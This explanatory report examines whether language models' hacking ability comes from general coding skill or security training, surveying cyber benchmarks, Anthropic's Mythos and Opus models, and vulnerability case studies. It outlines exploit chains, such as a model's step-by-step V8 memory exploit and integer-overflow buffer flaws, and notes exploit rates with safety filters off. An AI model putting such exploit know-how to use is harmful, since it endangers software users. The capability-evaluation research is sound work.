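# Does AI hacking ability come from general coding skill or from security training?

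## What does the question mean, and what skills make up hacking?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now find security flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. Over the same years, they have become better at programming, reasoning and working for hours without help. How much of their hacking ability comes from these general improvements is an open question. If most of it does, a company that makes a model better at programming will also make it better at hacking, even if the company doesn't want that. If hacking requires its own security data or practice, the company can choose how much of it to teach.

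Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has made different claims about the role of security training in two of its models. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it gave only to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have this ability, and attributed it to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. In July Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 and wrote in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it had "intentionally avoided" training the model on cyber tasks, as it had with the predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 still improved at those tasks. It came close to Mythos 5, the successor of Mythos Preview, at finding flaws but remained substantially behind at exploiting them.

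The April statement suggests that a leap in hacking ability needs no special training, but the July statement suggests that leaving out such training weakens a model in at least one part of the work. Anthropic did not say in its July announcement what security training Mythos 5 had, so the contrast between the two models suggests, but does not establish, that security training explains the difference.

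### The parts of an attack

"Hacking" covers a chain of activities that require different knowledge. An intruder usually starts with reconnaissance, which means learning what machines, services and accounts exist. Vulnerability discovery is finding a software flaw that an attacker could use. Exploit development is turning a known flaw into a working way to make the software do something unauthorized. Once inside, the intruder moves from machine to machine, often with stolen passwords, and must avoid detection throughout. Most of this chain appears in "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists its components as reconnaissance, exploitation, credential theft, movement between hosts and reverse engineering, which is working out what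 a compiled program does without its source code.

Of these activities, vulnerability discovery looks most like ordinary programming. In Carlini and colleagues' set-up, Mythos Preview read a project's source code, guessed where a flaw might lie, ran the program to check the guess, added debugging code where it helped, and wrote a bug report. A programmer tracking down a crash does much the same. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes one difference. Standard coding tests such as SWE-bench, where a model fixes a reported issue in an existing codebase, often call for a local change, whereas triggering a vulnerability requires building an input that steers the program from its entry point all the way to the flaw. Models tuned specially for SWE-bench did this in at most 2.0% of cases, while the best general models of 2025 did it in about 20%. Those scores are far out of date, but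 they suggest that "coding skill" is a loose term and that practice at fixing software issues does not necessarily carry over even to closely related work.

Exploit development is further from a programmer's routine work, because it happens where a programming language's normal guarantees have already failed. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 received a five-line script that crashed a debugging build of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, but did nothing harmful to the release build. The model reworked the script until the release build read memory beyond the end of an object. It used the leaked data to work out where things were in memory. It then forged an object that let it read any address, located the system's command-running function, and diverted one of the engine's internal calls to it. The result was arbitrary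 code execution (ACE), which lets an attacker run any code they choose on the target and is the usual mark of a full exploit. When the researchers switched the standard defenses back on, including the random placement of code and data in memory, GPT-5.4 could no longer achieve ACE.

That sequence has little in common with writing an application. It requires exact knowledge of how one engine arranges its memory, and patience through many steps that each depend on the one before. Any long software project requires that patience, but the knowledge of memory is much more specialized. A large part of the dispute is whether a model picks up that knowledge from learning to code in general, without security training.

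Reconnaissance and movement through a network are closer to system administration than to programming, and may involve no faulty code. AISI describes an attack in which an ordinary user could reach other users' workloads and data through a misconfiguration. The attack took five independent steps, and one frontier model found the whole path for under £150 of computing. AISI's engineers could follow the path but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

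Avoiding detection has no real counterpart in programming, since nobody watches a programmer for suspicious behavior and cuts off access. It is also the hacking skill that the tests cover worst. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* acknowledges that the institute's simulated networks do not penalize actions that would set off alarms. A model could therefore score high with an attack that any competent security team would notice in minutes.

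### How a model comes by a skill

A model can acquire a skill at several stages of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents and code. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, and training reinforces the behavior that led to success. For programming tasks, the check is typically a suite of software tests.

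Security work offers checks that are just as clear. One is a secret string that only a successful intruder could read. Another is a sanitizer, which is compiled into a program and halts it at the first illegal memory access. Carlini and colleagues say that such tools perfectly separate real memory bugs from imagined ones. Hacking is therefore about as convenient to train as coding, and a developer that didn't want to train it would have to leave out tasks that suit its methods very well.

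Test results also depend on elicitation, which is the tools, prompts and token budget that testers use to draw out what a model can do. (Tokens are the small units of text that a model reads and writes.) In the standard set-up of *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gained control of the program's flow on one V8 bug but did not run its own code. With OpenAI's own coding tool, the same model did run its own code on that bug. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress in its simulated networks at 100 million tokens, the most it allowed, so a low score can mean that the testers stopped early.

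Safeguards also lower scores, because these classifiers and refusals block requests without removing the underlying ability. Only tests with the safeguards off can therefore help show where that ability came from. In their ExploitGym runs, Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's default filters stopped GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88.2% of cases, and in the rest the model never got beyond reconnaissance. With the filters off, it produced 120 working exploits. Anthropic likewise sells one underlying model in two configurations, Fable 5 with additional safeguards for general use and Mythos 5 with the relevant safeguards lifted for a few trusted partners.

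### What "not trained on cyber" can mean

Read strictly, the phrase would mean that the model never saw security material. Anthropic has not claimed this for any of the models at issue, and a model that learns from the public web could hardly avoid such material. Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which feeds random inputs to open-source programs to find crashes, has found over 13,000 vulnerabilities since 2016, and the fixes are public. Wang and colleagues note in the CyberGym paper that attackers routinely work backward from fixes, because a fix reveals the details of the flaw. Google's kernelCTF program also publishes complete exploits for the Linux kernel, with detailed write-ups. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 lists the training data as public web text, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, with a knowledge cutoff of May 2026. It mentions deduplication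 and classification as filters but does not mention removing security writing.

A second reading is that the developer put no security tasks into fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which is the natural way to read the July statement about Opus 5. Anthropic claimed less in its April statement about Mythos Preview, saying that it did not train the model *to have* these capabilities, so the coding tasks could still have included some security problems. Its wording is weaker still in the Opus 5 system card ("did not deliberately train") and in its description of Sonnet 5, a smaller model, as "not a model optimized for cyber capabilities".

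The border between coding tasks and cyber tasks is also hard to draw. Repairing a memory overflow in a C program is software maintenance, but it also gives a model practice at recognizing memory overflows. Carlini and colleagues say that the improvements that make Mythos Preview better at patching flaws also make it better at exploiting them. A newsletter article, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, makes a stronger claim than Anthropic did, reporting that the company did not train the model "on security-related tasks" at all. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic does not disclose its data and methods, as a later article in the same newsletter, *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, notes of Opus 5.

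### Three views and their predictions

The byproduct view holds that general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy are enough to produce hacking ability. The April statement supports this view, as does Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities. In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), he attributed Mythos Preview's skill to its autonomy and reasoning. The view does not claim that coding skill alone is enough, so a model that writes excellent functions but loses track of its task after twenty minutes could fail at exploits without contradicting it.

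On the targeted-training view, a model needs security data or security tasks in training to make large gains in hacking ability. Security companies have an interest in this being true, and some report experience that fits it. David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that his company's agents passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, through additional training and human expertise. Slater is describing his own firm's product, and his account doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the experts. Any tools the experts built would be elicitation, which doesn't teach the model anything.

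On a mixed view, hacking ability rests on general coding skill, and security training helps more with some parts of an attack than with others. This view can fit almost any result unless its proponents specify those parts in advance. The discussion above suggests that security training should add least to vulnerability discovery, which is closest to programming, and more to exploit development.

| | Byproduct view | Targeted-training view | Mixed view |
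|---|---|---|---|
| General and cyber scores across models | Rise together, with few exceptions | Come apart wherever developers differ in their security training | Rise together, with security-trained models above the line |
| Models trained without cyber tasks | Hack about as well as other models of equal general ability | Stall at hacking while their programming improves | Improve at hacking but trail, mostly at exploitation |
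| Attempts at restraint | Leaving out cyber tasks achieves little; only weaker general models hack less | Leaving out cyber tasks holds hacking down at little cost to programming | Leaving out cyber tasks lowers some skills, and general progress erodes the effect |

The first row is the least useful for telling the views apart. The byproduct view predicts a strong correlation across models, but the other views are also consistent with one. A company with more money and computing power can improve its general training and add security training in the same year, and both scores will then rise together, whatever the cause.

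Models trained without cyber tasks make a better test, but a fair comparison needs two models that differ only in security training. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differ in other ways too. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator thezvi attributes Opus 5's weaker exploitation partly to the security training that Anthropic avoided. But he also treats Mythos as the bigger model, and a bigger model might handle long chains of dependent steps better in any subject.

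"Restraint" in the last row means limiting what a developer teaches a model. It doesn't include safeguards, because a company can block requests for exploits whichever of the three views is right. The views differ on what hacking ability the model would still have if someone got past the block.

### The tests

Much of the evidence consists of scores on a few tests. These tests measure different parts of an attack, and different groups run them.

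*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark and the oldest of those that matter here, uses capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, security puzzles that a contestant solves by breaking a prepared target and reading a hidden string. It contains 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions, in fields including cryptography, web security and forensics. It grades difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve each task, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

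CyberGym, also public, holds 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. The model receives a description of a flaw and the unrepaired code, and must produce an input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one. This measures whether a model can trigger a flaw someone else found. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a survey by a research group that tracks AI progress, describes both Cybench and CyberGym as essentially saturated, meaning the best models score near the maximum. Anthropic dropped CyberGym from its Opus 5 tests for that reason. A newer benchmark, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), tests whether agents can find, trigger and repair flaws, using 920 cases from 139 projects.

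ExploitBench tests how far a model can go beyond crashing a program. Lee and Brumley took 41 recent bugs in the V8 JavaScript engine, left the standard defenses on, and gave the model the patch for each bug. They divided exploitation into 16 capability flags in five tiers, from reaching the faulty code, through reading and writing memory at will, to arbitrary code execution. A program checks every flag, so the score shows how far a model gets. The code is open source.

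ExploitGym is broader and coarser. It covers 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel (869 in the version Anthropic used for Opus 5). The model starts with an input that triggers the flaw. To succeed, it must run unauthorized code and read a secret, and a judging model must agree that the exploit used the intended flaw. The benchmark is public, and its main results come from runs with the defenses off and a two-hour limit. Its creators told Epoch AI that perhaps only 60 to 70% of the flaws allow code execution, so even a perfect hacker would score well under 898.

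Anthropic runs two further tests of its own on its models. One, called OSS-Fuzz after Google's service, gives a model an entry point into a fully patched open-source program, with no hint of where a flaw might be. It grades the outcome in five steps, from a memory crash to full control of the program's execution. In a June 2026 survey of the field, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code and named this private test as perhaps the closest. Claims that a model is good at discovery and weak at exploitation therefore depend heavily on a test that outsiders cannot repeat. Anthropic has also changed the test, from roughly 7,000 entry points in the April version to about 830 in the July version, all with known crashing inputs, so raw counts from the two versions are not comparable.

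Anthropic's Firefox 147 test, developed with Mozilla, the browser's maker, starts from 50 categories of crash that an earlier Claude model found and Mozilla has since fixed. The model being tested has to work out which crashes are usable and build an exploit that copies a secret file. It attacks only the JavaScript engine, without the browser's process sandbox, so a perfect score doesn't show that the model could take over a real browser.

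CyScenarioBench, from the testing company Irregular, tests whole operations rather than single programs, with several stages, defensive monitoring and simulated employees. Irregular keeps the tasks private so they don't leak into training data, and AI developers publish their own scores. These scores need careful reading because they can differ for the same model. Epoch AI lists 36.7% for Mythos 5, from Anthropic's June launch, while the July system card gives 47.0% on a subset of nine challenges.

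AISI's tests include cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must carry out a multi-step attack. "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and the newer "Doing Life" adds basic protections such as antivirus software on every machine. Because AISI runs the ranges itself, they are the main check on developers' own figures. The agent starts with a foothold in the network and no one actively defends it, so AISI draws no conclusion about well-defended systems. Results can also differ between versions of the same model. A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, while an earlier one had finished it in 3.

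## Is finding vulnerabilities just careful reading of code?

Vulnerability discovery is the part of an attack that most resembles ordinary programming, so it should be the easiest part for the byproduct view to explain. On this view, a vulnerability is a bug, a place where a program does something its author did not intend. To find one, a person or a model has to work out what the code does and compare that with what the author assumed. Debugging and code review consist of the same comparison. For example, a programmer debugging a wrong invoice total follows the numbers from one function to the next until a value differs from what it should be. If this is right, training a model to debug and review code also trains it to find vulnerabilities, whether or not the developer intends it.

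Vulnerabilities are bugs, but most bugs are of no use to an attacker. Anyone looking for vulnerabilities therefore has to notice errors in code and also judge whether somebody could exploit them. Debugging clearly trains the first skill, but it is less obvious whether it trains the second.

### A buffer that is too small

A textbook flaw shows how finding vulnerabilities differs from reading code carefully. A program reads a file that starts with a count of its records, each 16 bytes long. The program multiplies the count by 16, reserves a buffer (a stretch of memory) of that many bytes, and copies in one record after another until it reaches the count. It stores both the count and the product as 32-bit unsigned integers, which cannot exceed 4,294,967,295.

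With a count of 1,000, the program reserves 16,000 bytes and works correctly. With a count of 268,435,457, the true product is 4,294,967,312, which is 16 more than 2^32. The computer keeps only the lowest 32 bits, so the stored result is 16. The program reserves room for one record and then starts copying more than 268 million. Starting with the second record, bytes chosen by the file's author overwrite memory that the program uses for something else.

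| Step in finding the flaw | What it takes |
|---|---|
| The count comes straight from the file | Tracing a value back to its source |
| The product can pass 2^32 and wrap around | Knowing how the language handles integers |
| The copying follows the count, not the size of the buffer | Comparing two lines that ought to agree |
| A count of 268 million matters although no real file has one | Asking "what if the sender is hostile?" |
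| The overrun could hit something worth overwriting | Asking what a hostile sender would gain |

A good reviewer routinely traces the count, remembers that integers wrap and compares the loop with the buffer, but might still not report a fault. A file with that many records would take up more than four gigabytes, so a reviewer thinking of honest users could reasonably conclude that nobody will ever produce one. A hostile sender, however, can write the number at the head of a small file and add only as many records as the attack requires. Asking who might send the file changes which inputs the reviewer treats as possible, even though it adds no fact about the code. The fix is then a single line that rejects any count above 268,435,455.

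Two flaws that Mythos Preview found in real software closely resemble this example. Carlini and colleagues describe one in FFmpeg, a library that decodes video. Its H.264 decoder divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each block of pixels. The table's entries are 16 bits, the slice counter is 32 bits, and an entry of 65,535 means that no slice owns the block. Real video uses a handful of slices per frame, but an attacker can build a frame with 65,536. One slice's number then equals the "no owner" mark, so the decoder treats a nonexistent block as a real neighbor and writes outside its memory. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 made it a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues say that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed it since, though they consider it hard to exploit.

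The other flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, had been in the code for 27 years. The code that handles acknowledgments of network data compares two position numbers by subtracting one from the other. This works as long as the numbers are within 2^31 of each other, as they always are in normal traffic. But the code checks only the end of an acknowledged range, not its start. If an attacker puts the start about 2^31 away, the subtraction overflows in two separate comparisons, and the code treats the same number as below one limit and above another. The kernel then writes through a null pointer and the machine crashes.

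In both cases the programmer's assumption was true of every honest sender, so no user would have run into the bug and reported it. Ordinary debugging starts from a symptom, but these bugs had none, so someone had to doubt the assumption without any sign that it was wrong.

It is easy to prompt a language model to read code with suspicion. Carlini and colleagues first had a model rate each file from 1 to 5, with the top rating for files that parse raw data from the Internet or handle logins. Starting with the highest-rated files, they then gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability in the program. On the shared-skill view, that prompt is enough because the model can do the rest by reading the code. A defender of the targeted-training view can answer that the prompt only helps a model that already knows what hostile senders do.

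### Where practitioners think the skill comes from

In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, Thomas Ptacek argues forcefully that finding vulnerabilities draws on the same skill as developing software. Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for a living, says the most important findings tended to be the boring ones. Ptacek describes researchers matching code against known classes of bug, then working out whether an attacker's input can reach the matching code. Coding agents are very good at software development, and Ptacek places vulnerabilities "at the apex of that skill".

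As evidence, Ptacek describes how Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. A short script gives the model the same prompt for every source file in a project, asking it to find an exploitable vulnerability, starting from that file. In a second pass, the model is asked to verify each report. Ptacek says Carlini told him that almost all of the resulting vulnerabilities are real. Ptacek had expected such work to need code indexers, fuzzers and other specialist tools, but the script used none of them.

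Ptacek says that frontier models have not only a feel for source code but also all the documented bug classes encoded in their weights, including stale pointers, mishandled integers and type confusion. That is security knowledge, which a model couldn't get just by reading code carefully. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, a blog post mainly about exploits, emphasizes such knowledge even more, crediting the agents' skill to countless CTF write-ups, research papers and conference talks. Both accounts are compatible with the byproduct view as long as public security writing counts as part of a model's general training. They don't support the stronger claim that a model could learn to find vulnerabilities from code alone.

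Ptacek also reports doubts from colleagues. One, whom he calls the smartest vulnerability researcher he knows, agrees that agents will find exploitable flaws nearly everywhere but sees these as variations on well-documented themes. Many techniques have never been written up, and it is unclear whether models can reinvent them. Another colleague expects the most successful people to be those who can combine agents with formal methods and program analysis tools.

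Sean Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes a case that comes closer to pure reading. Heelan gave OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, source code from ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The model had no tools and could not run anything. It reported a flaw that Heelan had not known about. Two connections can share one session, and when one of them logs off, the kernel frees the user's record while the other connection may still be using it. To see this, a reader has to track what two threads do to one object at the same time, which programmers also have to do when they debug some rare crashes.

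Heelan had proposed fixing a related flaw by clearing a pointer after releasing the memory behind it, but this left a short window in which another thread could still use the pointer. In the same runs, o3 identified this problem in some reports but repeated Heelan's mistake in others. Heelan attributes the model's usefulness to code reasoning, programming and problem solving, and doesn't mention security training. But Heelan supplied part of the security knowledge by specifying in the prompt which class of flaw to look for.

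### What small models recognize

If careful reading is most of the skill, a very large model may not be necessary. AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding and patching flaws, made this case within two days of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, isolated the relevant code from projects in which Mythos Preview had found its showcase flaws and gave it to small, inexpensive models. One of the flaws was in FreeBSD's file-sharing server, where a function copies a credential of up to 400 bytes from a network packet into a buffer with only 96 bytes left. All eight models Fort tried spotted the overflow. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

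The models' results differed much more on the OpenBSD flaw. GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, reconstructed the whole chain of errors, including the overflow in the comparisons. Kimi K2 reconstructed most of it. Qwen3 32B had rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but rated the OpenBSD code as robust.

These models had a lot of help. Fort had already picked the function, and he told the models that the length of the credential came from a network packet, which is equivalent to telling them about the hostile sender in the buffer example. Some prompts also included hints, such as advice to consider wraparound, which is the crucial idea in the OpenBSD case. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the sceptics' arguments, objects to the test on these grounds. Fort concedes this and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an autonomous scan.

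Chase Brower, a reader of Fort's article, found a more serious problem. One of the models still reported a vulnerability when given the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort then tested a set of models on both versions, three times each. Among the six models with complete results, every run on the old code found the flaw, but 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code also reported one. Three of the six models reported a flaw in the repaired code every time, so their perfect scores on the old code are very little evidence that they can find the bug.

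Most of the false reports were based on the claim that a negative length could slip past the new check. The variable is unsigned, so it can't be negative, and the rules of C would defeat the trick even if it were signed. The models could describe an overflow bug and a common way around a length check, but they got the behavior of this particular code wrong. Many models made the same kind of mistake in another of Fort's tests, a few lines of Java that resemble a classic database attack. The program puts the user's input into a list, removes the first element and then reads the second, which is a harmless constant. Many models, including large ones, recognized the dangerous pattern and wrongly reported that the user's input reached the database. Of 13 Anthropic models, only Opus 4.6 passed without reservation.

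This favors the shared-skill argument, because even tiny models made plenty of security associations, while accurate reading was scarce. However, the models' rankings differed considerably between tasks, which suggests that accurate reading isn't a single skill. GPT-OSS-120b solved the OpenBSD flaw and failed on the Java list, while a much smaller model in the same family did the reverse. Fort concludes that capability is "jagged". But many of the entries in his comparison come from a single run, and Qwen3 32B answered the Java question correctly in three of four attempts, so some of the jaggedness could be chance.

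False alarms matter far more in a whole codebase than in a snippet. Suppose a project has 5,000 functions, five of them flawed. A model that flags all five and two thirds of the sound ones returns 3,335 reports, or 667 for each real flaw. The repaired FreeBSD function was unusually easy to mistake for a flawed one, so the error rate on ordinary code should be lower. But even a 5% rate would produce about 250 false reports alongside the five real ones.

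Heelan's experiment roughly measures how the difficulty grows with the amount of code. When o3 received about 3,300 lines that contained a known flaw, it found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs, reported no bug in 66 and produced 28 false reports. When it received about 12,000 lines, it found the same flaw in 1 of 100 runs. Current models are far better than o3, but curl, a project of moderate size, has 176,000 lines. Large codebases also make the cost of a search hard to state. Carlini and colleagues spent under $20,000 on about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, which produced the flaw described above and several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

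Things other than the model can close some of this gap. AISLE credits its system with more than 180 confirmed flaws across over 30 projects, including 15 in the encryption library OpenSSL, and Fort argues that the value lies in the targeting, checking and triage around the model. In support, AISLE cites public credits for its flaws and a ranking by an academic group at UC Berkeley in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*. In a comment on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, the company's side distinguished this record from its "toy experiments" with tiny models. That distinction is fair, but it also means the record isn't evidence of what the small models can do. AISLE uses a range of models, including Anthropic's, inside a system that security experts built, and the company has a commercial reason to say the system is what matters.

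### Results in curl and at 21 organizations

Curl, a program and library for transferring data over networks, is in nearly every phone, car and television, and its maintainers have searched it for flaws for decades. In May 2026 someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned it on their behalf. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, lead developer Daniel Stenberg (2026) writes that the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the maintainers accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others described behavior that curl's documentation already explains, and the last was an ordinary bug. Stenberg saw no sign that the model found more advanced flaws than earlier AI tools had, and called the excitement around it mainly marketing.

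Those earlier tools, from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI, had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl in the preceding eight to ten months, including fixes for probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Epoch AI infers that AI systems were already very good at finding vulnerabilities before Mythos Preview, and had found whatever it would otherwise have found in curl.

Curl did have other flaws, however. In *curl up 2026 summary*, published later that month, Stenberg (2026) counted twelve confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication, a record for the project, with more than one new security report arriving per day. By November, the year's total of confirmed vulnerabilities had reached 81. Some of these may have entered the code after the scan, but it is hard to believe that all of them did. The scan had missed vulnerabilities that other people, many of them also using AI, later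 found. But it was only one scan, on an unknown budget, and a thousand runs like those Carlini and colleagues made on OpenBSD might have found more. In Firefox, Mythos Preview found more than 270 vulnerabilities, though Security Affairs' *The world’s most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic’s Mythos, found only one flaw* reports that Mozilla said elite human researchers could have found every one of them.

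Stenberg's description of how the AI tools work is better evidence of where the skill comes from than the tally. He says they flag code that doesn't match its comments, departs from the specifications of the network protocols curl implements, or breaks the rules of other people's libraries. In each case, the tool compares code with what someone assumed about it. Stenberg has not yet seen an AI tool find a new *kind* of vulnerability, as Ptacek's doubting colleague would expect if the skill rests on documented examples. But human researchers rarely find new kinds either, so this is weak evidence of a difference between them and the models.

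In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source projects, sent curl a larger batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. They classed 36 as "just bugs", found nothing wrong in three cases, and rejected one report that had the problem backwards and proposed a patch that would have introduced the flaw it described. Stenberg doesn't know which model the service uses.

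Of the 45 reports, 41 identified real faults in the code, but the maintainers considered only five to be security problems. The reports showed good reading of code but poor judgment about attackers, the part that the shared-skill argument explains least. Stenberg likewise considered the reports high-quality but thought far too many of their findings were labelled vulnerabilities. About 80% of the reports described bugs that were not security problems, compared with an average of about 43% among those curl had received earlier in the year.

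The contrast is less stark than it seems, because the scanner had rated 44 of the 45 findings as low severity. In most cases its rating differed from the maintainers' by a single step, and curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues got better results with Mythos Preview's severity ratings. Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its rating in 89% of cases, though a final run of the model had already filtered out minor problems. The two results are compatible if models judge serious flaws well but have trouble telling a trivial vulnerability from an ordinary bug.

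Curl also shows how narrow the textbook example is. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language would have prevented 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities. The other 67 are different kinds of mistakes, which need not cause a crash and which a sanitizer can't confirm are real. For these, a model has to rely on its understanding of what the program should do.

A second set of evidence from the field is much larger and harder to interpret. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 organizations entered in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise began the month Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview.

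But the model arrived at the same time as new funding, with Anthropic committing up to $100 million in usage credits and OpenAI running a program of its own. Extra spending can raise the number of vulnerabilities found even if the models haven't improved. Heelan argues in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that vulnerability discovery had already reached the point where using more tokens gets more results, and cites OpenAI's Aardvark project, where more tokens produced more and better findings. Epoch AI accepts that the spike could reflect higher spending and that earlier models might have found the same flaws. To separate the two effects, someone would have to run an old and a new model on the same code with the same budget.

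Opus 5, which Anthropic says it did not train on cyber tasks, came close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws. This is more relevant to whether the skill comes from coding or from security training than the CVE counts, which can't show where Mythos Preview's skill came from even if the model deserves all the credit for them.

### Working code that is not secure

Finding vulnerabilities seems to take more than careful reading, since a model that programs well can still often fail to keep them out of its own code. *Claude Fable 5* (Luca Compagna, 2026) reports tests by the security company Endor Labs of Anthropic's Fable 5 on 200 coding tasks from real projects with known vulnerabilities. The model passed the functionality tests in 59.8% of tasks and the security tests in 19.0%, so at most about a third of its working solutions were also secure.

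One of the tasks shows how such a gap can arise. When someone requested a missing file, Streamlit, a tool for building web applications, returned an error message that repeated the requested path. The message was correct and helpful, but it let an attacker put a script into the path and have the victim's browser run it. A programmer who thinks only about what users need has no reason to object to that message. Fable 5 saw the problem and removed the path from the response, which no combination of model and coding tool had managed before in Compagna's tests.

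The overall figures call for some caution, partly because Endor Labs sells security products. Fifteen runs also exceeded the 40-minute limit, more than with any other model the company had tested. Some of the security tests are so close to the original fix that a different but sound fix would fail them. Compagna excludes those tests from the metrics he calls fair.

Compagna also found the model reproducing known repairs from memory in 33 tasks. For the numerical library NumPy, it wrote 34 lines identical to the original fix. In another project, it added a comment with the vulnerability's CVE number, which appeared in neither the task nor the code. These cases inflate the security score, so Compagna's fair metrics exclude them too. They are also relevant to the phrase "not trained on cyber", because published repairs contain security lessons and Fable 5 had evidently memorized some of them.

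Defenders of the shared-skill argument can reply that the gap comes from inattention rather than inability. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Mythos 5 scored at the top of Anthropic's cyber tests, so the same weights can evidently recognize vulnerabilities when prompted to look for them. Fable 5's safeguards don't explain the gap, since Compagna saw no refusals in any of the 200 tasks. The two jobs also tolerate different amounts of error. A search agent can make a thousand attempts and needs to succeed only once, whereas a programmer has to avoid every serious flaw on the first try, so a moderately reliable model would be good at finding vulnerabilities but bad at writing secure code.

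Inattention may not fully explain the failures, because Compagna describes the tasks as vulnerability fixing. If the instructions to the model did too, then it failed in most cases despite being told that security was the point. A fair test would run the same tasks twice, once with the ordinary request and once with an added instruction to consider what an attacker might do, but Compagna reports no such comparison. If the added instruction raised the security score a lot, that would mean the model had the skill and needed a reminder. If the score stayed near 19%, the claim that good programmers' habits carry over to security would be doubtful even for finding vulnerabilities.

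Such a test would also need to track the functional score, because asking about security has side effects. Fort suspects that the wording of his prompts pushed the models toward reporting flaws, and most of them reported flaws in a function that had already been fixed. A model prompted in a similar way while writing code might add checks that block legitimate users, which would make its programs safer partly by making them do less.

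## Do human programmers make good hackers, and hackers good programmers?

Researchers have tested whether reminding human programmers about attackers makes their code safer, and have compared how well the same people build software and break it. Compagna did not test such a reminder on Fable 5. If hacking skill comes with programming skill, good programmers should find vulnerabilities without special training, and should find most of what they missed once someone tells them to look. The studies support the first prediction only weakly. They support the second for well-known kinds of flaw, but much less for others.

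### Builders and breakers

The most direct comparison comes from Build It, Break It, Fix It, a series of programming contests. Teams had about two weeks to write a program to a specification that included security goals. One such program was a bank and a cash machine that exchange messages over a network an attacker controls. Teams then had about two weeks to read each other's source code and submit test cases that exposed defects. Finding a security flaw earned more points than finding an ordinary bug, and teams received separate scores for building and breaking.

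Ruef, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, analyzed 108 teams that took part in the breaking phase. Teams that had also produced a qualifying program found about 5.4 more security bugs than teams that had not, after adjusting for team size and the programming problem. Parker, Hicks and colleagues (2019), in an extended *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, added another contest, bringing the total to 141 teams. The advantage shrank to about 4.0 bugs (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 7.9), which is barely statistically significant. Because the larger data set includes the smaller one, the second result does not independently confirm the first. Four bugs is still a large difference in this setting, about the same as that associated with three extra team members, at roughly 1.2 bugs each.

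However, "qualifying" is a low bar. The program had to compile, pass the correctness tests, and not be deliberately hard to read. Of the 141 teams, 115 qualified, 18 tried and failed, and 8 never tried. The result therefore compares teams that qualified with the 26 that didn't, and can't show whether excellent programmers break software better than average ones.

The advantage also has several possible explanations. The 18 teams that failed may have been weaker programmers, which would support the byproduct view. Parker and colleagues mention this possibility, but their main explanation is that building a program teaches a team how similar programs can fail. After two weeks on a banking protocol, a team knows where the protocol is easy to get wrong. Commitment could also explain part of the difference, because a team that gives up in the first phase may not work hard in the second. Ruef and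 colleagues did not assign teams at random, and they say their models show only correlation.

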